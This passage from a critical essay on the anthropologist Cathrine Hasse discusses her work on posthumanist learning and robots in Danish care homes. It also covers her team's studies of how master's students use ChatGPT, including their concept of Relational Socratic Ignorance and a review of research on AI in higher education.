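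Hasse had made a more specific claim in a seminar at the University of Edinburgh, probably in 2016. According to live notes published by EDINA, a digital services centre at the university, she said that algorithms could make convincing representations but could not reason from them. She was drawing on inferentialism, the philosophical view that understanding a concept means being able to use it in giving and asking for reasons. Someone asked whether we should build machines that reason in this way if we could. She answered that, as she understood it, this was virtually impossible, but that she might be wrong. A system that finds a new mathematical proof has reasoned in the relevant sense, because others can check each step. Hasse could still reply that the system has no stake in the community whose rules it follows, but that objection concerns its membership of the community rather than its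 ability to reason.

Her distinction between producing good work and learning as a person remains useful for education. Rousse and Scapini argue in the Journal of Expertise that generative AI challenges the Dreyfus account because novices can now produce work that used to require a long apprenticeship. They ask how people will develop expert intuition if that apprenticeship disappears, and propose rebuilding it with AI under the guidance of human mentors.

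### Posthumanist learning

Hasse developed her own account in *Posthumanist Learning: What Robots and Cyborgs Teach Us about Being Ultra-Social* (Routledge, 2020). By "ultra-social" she means that humans learn collectively before they learn as individuals. They can think for themselves only because they have learned to use tools, words and norms that others have already made. Vygotsky is again her main source. Since groups learn different things, collective learning also explains why human cultures differ so much. In 2021 she discussed the book on a Vanderbilt University podcast, Anderson and Bruff's *Episode 095*, where one topic was why teaching humans is harder than teaching gorillas.

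Hasse uses "posthumanist" to mean that people have never been separate from their surroundings. Transhumanists such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil hope that technology will let people improve on their biological bodies or leave them behind. Hasse told the Edinburgh audience that this hope continues an old picture of the human being as a separate, rational individual who improves himself. In her view, there is no such individual to upgrade. People's connection to their surroundings is easier to see in cyborgs, in the sense of people with pacemakers, hearing aids or sensors, because it is hard to say where the person stops and the device begins. Posthumanist learning therefore includes materials and machines, though the human learner stays at the centre, as in her earlier book.

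Robots serve mainly as a contrast. The Japanese engineer Hiroshi Ishiguro builds humanlike robots to find out what a human is. One of them, the Telenoid, is a pale figure with stumps for arms. He wanted it to express the "pure human", without nationality, ethnicity, gender or class. If Hasse is right that people become human by learning a particular culture, removing those traits does not leave a purer human.

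In 2019 Hasse's team visited Ishiguro's laboratory in Osaka, which has a robot double of Ishiguro that has appeared in films and prompted much philosophical discussion. Hasse sat behind a screen and operated the robot with an ordinary game controller. It moved its lips and hands and spoke her words in a metallic male voice. She calls it a telephone in the form of a waxwork. The robots she had seen that ran by themselves, such as SILBOT and Paro, were far less convincing. She also noticed that engineers in all the laboratories treated their robots as machines in their daily work, whatever they said about them in films.

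This is good evidence against taking demonstrations at face value. Hasse also makes the stronger claim that a robot's core contains only step-by-step instructions and binary numbers. That is true of its computer, but it doesn't show what the whole system can do, just as a description of nerve cells doesn't show what a person can do.

### What people make of robots over time

Hasse (2022), in *Language and Robots*, applies these ideas in a reply to the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. He had suggested that people stop treating robots as machines as they talk to them, and "it" becomes "he" or "she". Hasse thinks people usually begin with expectations from films and treat a robot as someone to talk to, then find its talk empty, lose interest, and come to see it as a machine. She counts her 2018 article *How robots challenge institutional practices* among the studies that followed robots from laboratories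 into everyday life in Denmark, where staff and residents gradually changed their minds about what a robot was.

She supports this with drawings that Danish schoolchildren made in 2015 and 2016. Most of the children drew lifelike companions that could talk, dance or watch films. Those who drew much more machinelike robots had built some at a school event, had a brother who did, or had a similar connection. This fits her view that practical experience changes what a word means to someone. But the comparison is between different children, not the same children before and after such experience, and a child from a family that builds robots may always have thought of them differently.

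There were exceptions in the care homes too. One woman with dementia talked to Paro for a whole night. People also kept talking with robots that a hidden human operated. They may have tired of the other robots either because those robots conversed poorly or because there was no person behind them. Hasse's cases don't show which, because the robots that conversed well all had an operator. A robot that runs on a modern language model could help settle this, since it converses well without an operator. If people still lost interest in it, Hasse's argument would be much stronger.

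Hasse ends *Mennesketeknologi* with a worry that complicates her own theory. Films present humanlike robots as self-contained individuals, and she thinks this makes them a poor likeness of people, who depend on one another. But if humans are as changeable as anthropologists have shown, they might become less social, like the robots.

*Show me your office*, an interview with Hasse in Aarhus University's newspaper, Omnibus, dates from the REELER period. In it she says that people's brains are so adaptable that "we are the ones who will end up adapting to the machines", so it matters who takes part in developing them. Her own studies suggest that adaptation is less one-sided. The staff who rearranged their working day around SILBOT also changed the robot, although they could do so only after their employer had bought it.

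## Students and generative AI, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 for general use, not for teaching. Students brought it into universities themselves, whereas Danish managers had bought SILBOT and left their staff to make it work. Universities had to find out what ChatGPT was good for while people were already using it. Hasse had studied the arrival of new technology in other people's workplaces for more than a decade before ChatGPT reached her own.

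She is a full professor in educational anthropology at DPU's Emdrup campus in Copenhagen, according to her Aarhus University profile, revised in August 2026. She is also affiliated with SHAPE, the university's digital citizenship initiative, which funded her project on ChatGPT, as she explains in Aarhus University's *Meet a SHAPE researcher*. She has probably handed over the research programme she used to lead. An undated Danish School of Education page, *Future Technology, Culture and Learning*, still lists her as its director, but Aarhus University's *Maja Hojer Bruun* lists Bruun, now also a professor, as the convener. Bruun's page appears to be newer, since it lists a current project running to 2027.

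### Eleven answers to one question

Hasse, Bruun and their colleague Kasper Ørsted Knaap wanted to know how students' earlier learning affects what they ask a chatbot and what they do with its answers. In May and June 2023, Hasse and colleagues held two all-day workshops, mainly for master's students in educational anthropology, where participants used ChatGPT-3.5.

The participants first had five minutes to answer the question "What is education?" in about five lines, without any aids. They then split into two groups. Group A spent half an hour developing the answer with ChatGPT, while group B worked with a three-page text from their field. Everyone revised their answer, the groups swapped, and everyone wrote a final version of about half a page. The researchers interviewed the participants together the same day and collected all the texts and up to 100 pages of exchanges with ChatGPT.

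The researchers deliberately kept the question open and did not mention the degree programme, because they wanted to see how each person would interpret the question. Seven of the eleven first answers touched on *dannelse*, the Danish counterpart of the German *Bildung*, which means education that forms the whole person and goes beyond job skills. Five of those seven participants had trained as schoolteachers, and *dannelse* is part of the official purpose of Danish schools.

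None of ChatGPT's first replies mentioned it. A participant called Alice (all names are pseudonyms) learned from ChatGPT that education is a process of acquiring knowledge, skills and competences, and a way to prepare people for society and the labour market.

Thulla had written that education also means developing as a human being and finding new ways to relate to others, and she held on to this when ChatGPT's answers went in another direction. She wrote in her third prompt that she did not want a focus on academic learning and growth, and in her fifth that she was not interested in adapting to a changing labour market. Others argued with ChatGPT in the same way but got little they could use. Kirsten, a trained teacher, found that her first and last answers were very similar, and Alice thought she could have managed without the chatbot.

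Lydia used much of what ChatGPT gave her. Her final text opened with a distinction between formal and informal teaching that the researchers traced to her chat. She also adopted ChatGPT's diplomatic tone, writing that education "can have many different purposes" and varies with country, culture and individual preference. In the interview she said she had let ChatGPT lead her a little too much, and that it had sent her off on tangents and reminded her how flighty she could be.

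Hasse attributes the difference to the participants' cultural resources. Teacher training had given some of them an idea of education to defend, while the others were more likely to accept ChatGPT's emphasis on the labour market. She sees a risk of inequality, because students who already know a field can get more out of the same chatbot.

Students can resist ChatGPT without learning much, though. Hasse and colleagues concede that repeatedly pushing it back to dannelse can keep a student from asking deeper questions. Kirsten kept her own frame, but her answer hardly changed all day, which doesn't suggest that she learned much about education. Lydia at least ended with a clear idea of what she needed to practise.

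### Relational Socratic Ignorance

Hasse's remedy starts from the trial of Socrates in 399 BC. In Plato's account, Socrates said he was wiser than a man who mistakenly thought he knew something, because Socrates did not think he knew what he didn't. Hasse and her colleagues add that even Socrates' ignorance concerned a particular matter, what made an Athenian nobleman virtuous. Their concept, Relational Socratic Ignorance (RSU in Danish), means being aware that what one does not know, and should ask about, depends on the academic field one is working in. It does not refer to Socratic dialogue, a technique of questioning.

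To explore the workshop question, "What is education?", an economics student might ask ChatGPT how much an extra year of schooling raises wages. A student of educational anthropology might ask how different societies decide who counts as an educated person, and which assumptions about this underlie the Danish idea of dannelse. Either prompt would probably get a more useful answer than the original question, but a student needs to know some anthropology to think of the second one. Hasse and colleagues therefore want teachers to explain the questions their field studies, which they distinguish from giving general advice on prompting.

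Good teachers have always done this, and Hasse and colleagues say that students need it with or without ChatGPT. ChatGPT makes it more urgent because a newcomer like Lydia gets no signal that her question is beside the point. Hasse's colleagues in the union canteen reacted to her mistake, but ChatGPT gives a polite and fluent answer even to a question that an anthropologist would find irrelevant.

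Aarhus University's *Socratic Ignorance in Working with Generative AI Chatbots* describes how the project also turned the idea into a teaching design. Students ask ChatGPT open questions and compare its answers with their own preconceptions and what they have learned in their field. The researchers assess the students' prompts, their criticism of the output and an essay reflecting on their own ignorance, and interview them afterwards. These measures could show whether students have become more thoughtful users of a chatbot, but not whether they know more anthropology than classmates who spent the same hours reading.

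### What the workshops can support

Hasse calls the study early and qualitative. It is also very small, and the researchers taught on the programme, so they knew the participants and had firm views about which answers suited the field. The paper contains two mistakes that don't affect its argument. Hasse and colleagues first report eleven students and one teacher, but their description of the two days adds up to ten students and one teacher, including two students who helped at both workshops. They also date the SHAPE grant to spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed, when they presumably mean 2023.

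The comparison between the students and ChatGPT is a bigger problem. The students knew they were in a workshop on educational anthropology, but ChatGPT received only the question and gave a dictionary-style definition. Plenty of Danes might do the same if a stranger asked them, so the absence of dannelse from ChatGPT's answer is weak evidence that the model had an American outlook. Hasse and colleagues think the omission probably came from training on mainly English-language texts, but they did not test this by, for example, telling ChatGPT which course the question was for.

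They also seem to have judged the students more generously than ChatGPT. Thulla never used the word dannelse in her first answer, but they present that answer as an example of the theme because she wrote about developing as a human being. One of ChatGPT's first replies mentioned values, attitudes, intellectual development and personal growth. The reply was less substantial than Thulla's and more about the individual, but it was not only about jobs.

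Hasse and colleagues acknowledge that a student can ask ChatGPT to explain dannelse or Bildung. But they argue that the student must first think of asking, and that people are often unaware of their own frame of reference. When participants did ask, the answers covered many topics but included little about the formed human being at the centre of the Danish idea.

The three-page text also influenced students. Group B used it to write their prompts, and Hasse and colleagues acknowledge that it led students towards the frame their teachers had defined as relevant. The workshops therefore show two outside influences, one of which the teachers approved of, rather than a comparison between students' own thinking and a machine's influence. There are good reasons to prefer the teachers' influence, since students enrol to learn a field from people who know it, but a student who repeats the text may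 have understood as little as one who repeats ChatGPT.

The model also matters, because ChatGPT-3.5 is far behind the chatbots available in late 2026. Hasse and colleagues wrote in 2025 that ChatGPT could not establish a relevant academic frame by itself, but their evidence dates from 2023. They argue that more Danish training data would not solve the problem, because academic fields within Denmark also differ. That seems right, since no chatbot can identify a student's course without information about it. But the student can describe the course in a sentence or upload the syllabus, and the chatbot can prompt for it. The part of the finding that will probably last is that what students already know affects what they ask and which answers they accept.

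### A critical review of the research

The team had looked for similar studies in spring 2023 and found only three based on empirical research into practice. Hasse told Aarhus University that the team then screened nearly 14,000 articles from 2018 to spring 2024 in a much larger search. Bruun, Krause-Jensen and Hasse reviewed the remaining 141 studies, all on the humanities and social sciences, in *Store sprogmodeller og AI-chatbots på videregående uddannelser* ("Large language models and AI chatbots in higher education", 2024).

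They found that computer scientists had done most of the research, and that very little of it followed students and teachers at work. Many researchers tested systems they had built themselves. Others relied on questionnaires in which students rated their own learning, or treated completed exercises and time spent on a platform as evidence of learning. In a Taiwanese study by Hu and colleagues, 123 students took a course in creative thinking with a system that predicted who would pass. It greeted a student by name and showed a 72% probability of passing, but the students' results did not improve.

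Many of the studies do report gains. Bruun and colleagues cite work by Gombert, Wambsganss and others as apparently showing that language models can improve learning and engagement, largely through quick individual feedback. They object that such studies seldom define learning, and that a grade means little if AI helped to write the text. The second objection is strong when students used AI on the graded work. But if students do better on a test they take without AI, they have learned whatever the test measures, even if the researchers had no theory of learning. The positive studies therefore need sorting by how they tested students, and some may still be evidence of learning.

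Bruun and colleagues are also right to be wary of researchers who evaluate their own inventions. The same caution applies to the workshops, because Hasse's team studied its own students and then proposed its own concept as the remedy.

The review advises universities to wait for more peer-reviewed research on practice before making decisions about chatbots. This was hard advice to follow. Aarhus University had already allowed chatbots in all its courses in August 2024, unless a course specified otherwise, partly because a ban was impossible to enforce. In an experiment by Perkins and colleagues that the review describes, university staff identified only 54.5% of the assignments written with AI, even with detection software. Universities could also wait indefinitely for settled evidence, because the published studies of students' experiences were, as Bruun and colleagues note, probably already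 out of date.

### Reading and writing to save time

In *Skrivning, læsning, tekst og refleksiv tænkning med generativ AI på humanistiske videregående uddannelser* (Bruun, Krause-Jensen and Hasse, 2025), the same three researchers turned from the literature to their students' daily work. The article draws again on the workshops and adds a year of observation in 2023 and 2024, when Bruun and Jakob Krause-Jensen taught first-year master's students. They invited the whole year group of about 60 to two focus groups, and six students came to each. Nine students also sent in chat excerpts or screenshots. Bruun and colleagues think these students were among the more engaged, and do not claim they were typical.

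They start with four criticisms of research on AI in education. It tends to treat learning as information processing in the head, although people learn in social and practical situations. It concentrates on the individual learner, whereas Danish education relies heavily on classes and study groups. It leaves out the teacher or reduces teaching to separate tasks, such as marking. And it takes too little account of how text relates to understanding, now that a well-written assignment no longer shows that the student has understood the subject.

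The students used chatbots mainly to get through their reading. Many were not used to academic English, so they asked for Danish summaries or explanations of difficult concepts. A popular program, ChatPDF, summarised any article they uploaded and suggested three questions about it. Some said the summaries motivated them to read. Students also used summaries when short of time, and filed them with their own notes.

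Bruun and colleagues worry most about students who file a chatbot's summary instead of writing their own notes. In their view, taking notes is valuable mainly for the thinking it requires, which these students skip. The argument draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who described reflective thinking as laborious because it requires people to stay in doubt instead of accepting their first idea.

The worry is plausible, but the study did not measure what the students understood. Whether the worry is justified also depends on what they would have done otherwise. A summary is a poor substitute for reading Michel Foucault, but a student with no time left might have come to class unprepared without one.

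One student used ChatGPT more productively. She half remembered Judith Butler's theory of performance, asked what it was called in English, and got the answer "performativity". She then asked who had written about language and performativity, recognised two of the names it listed, and found their text among her own course readings. A teacher asked whether the library could not have done the same. She said it could, but she didn't know how, although all the students had taken a short course in library searching.

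Bruun and colleagues argue that using a chatbot well requires the knowledge that students are at university to acquire, so beginners need more teaching rather than less. This student's experience partly supports their argument, because she could use the list only after doing some of the reading. But it also shows that a little knowledge can be enough, and that a chatbot can help a student find the right term for a half-formed question.

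Another student gave ChatGPT the official learning goals of a module to make sure that her assignment met them. Bruun and colleagues accept that universities are partly to blame for this, because they have written goals so explicit that students can easily turn them into a prompt. They want written assignments to come with a conversation in which students show how they think. Oral exams of this kind used to be standard in the humanities, but some universities dropped them to save money, and cost remains the main obstacle to bringing them back.

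### Chatbots as teachers

Hasse and her colleagues write that their findings are neither a criticism of ChatGPT nor a warning against using it. But they think it cannot take over the teacher's role, even in teaching adapted to individual students, because it cannot recognise its own ignorance. This continues Hasse's 2019 argument that machines do not learn as people do. The 2025 article adds the educational philosopher Gert Biesta's point that a teacher has to bring something new into the situation.

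The best evidence for this view concerns a small task, writing questions to guide students' reading. Teachers on the programme often send students such questions, and in one focus group students compared them with questions from ChatPDF. They found that ChatPDF's questions stayed close to the text and focused on facts, while their teachers asked them to notice how an author used a concept or to connect one reading with another. A PhD student who taught the same group had tried to produce reading questions with ChatGPT and thought it did badly, because the questions did not match what she wanted the students to get from the text.

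However, ChatPDF had only the uploaded article to work from, while the teachers knew the whole course. A current chatbot with all the readings and the teacher's aims might do much better. Bruun and colleagues also argue that teachers work out what they want from a text by writing the questions, so teachers who delegate the task would lose something too, even with better software.

Students may not draw the line between humans and machines where Hasse does. Dalsgaard and Prilop (2025) found that Danish upper-secondary students used AI tools for tasks ranging from producing text to getting feedback and explanations, and described chatbots as artificial humans in the role of teachers or peers. This fits poorly with Hasse's view that people who talk to robots soon come to see them as machines, though a student can call a chatbot a teacher without believing that it is one. Nordentoft and Jensen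 (2025) found that master's students on a counselling course were more ambivalent. They wavered between trust and distrust, and between wanting the right answers from a chatbot and wanting a dialogue they could learn from.

In an interview with Aarhus University, Christopher Neil Prilop takes a position close to Hasse's. He thinks AI can improve learning, but that students will mostly use it to outsource their work unless someone teaches them how to learn with it. Prilop thinks students above all need to understand how learning happens, while Hasse puts more weight on knowing the questions people ask in their particular field. A student may well need both. Lydia probably did, since she could see afterwards that she had drifted but had no firm frame to return to.

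Hasse told Aarhus University that larger and more varied studies would follow. The team is working on testing RSU in other subjects and degree programmes, and on course designs and training for teachers. It also wants to find out whether RSU can reduce the differences between students who arrive with different knowledge. Hasse has also returned to gender, the subject of her European physics project. Aarhus University's *Publications* lists her 2026 chapter "Exploring Gendered ChatGPT Entanglements", in a book that brings together feminist theory and postphenomenology, the school of philosophy Don Ihde founded.
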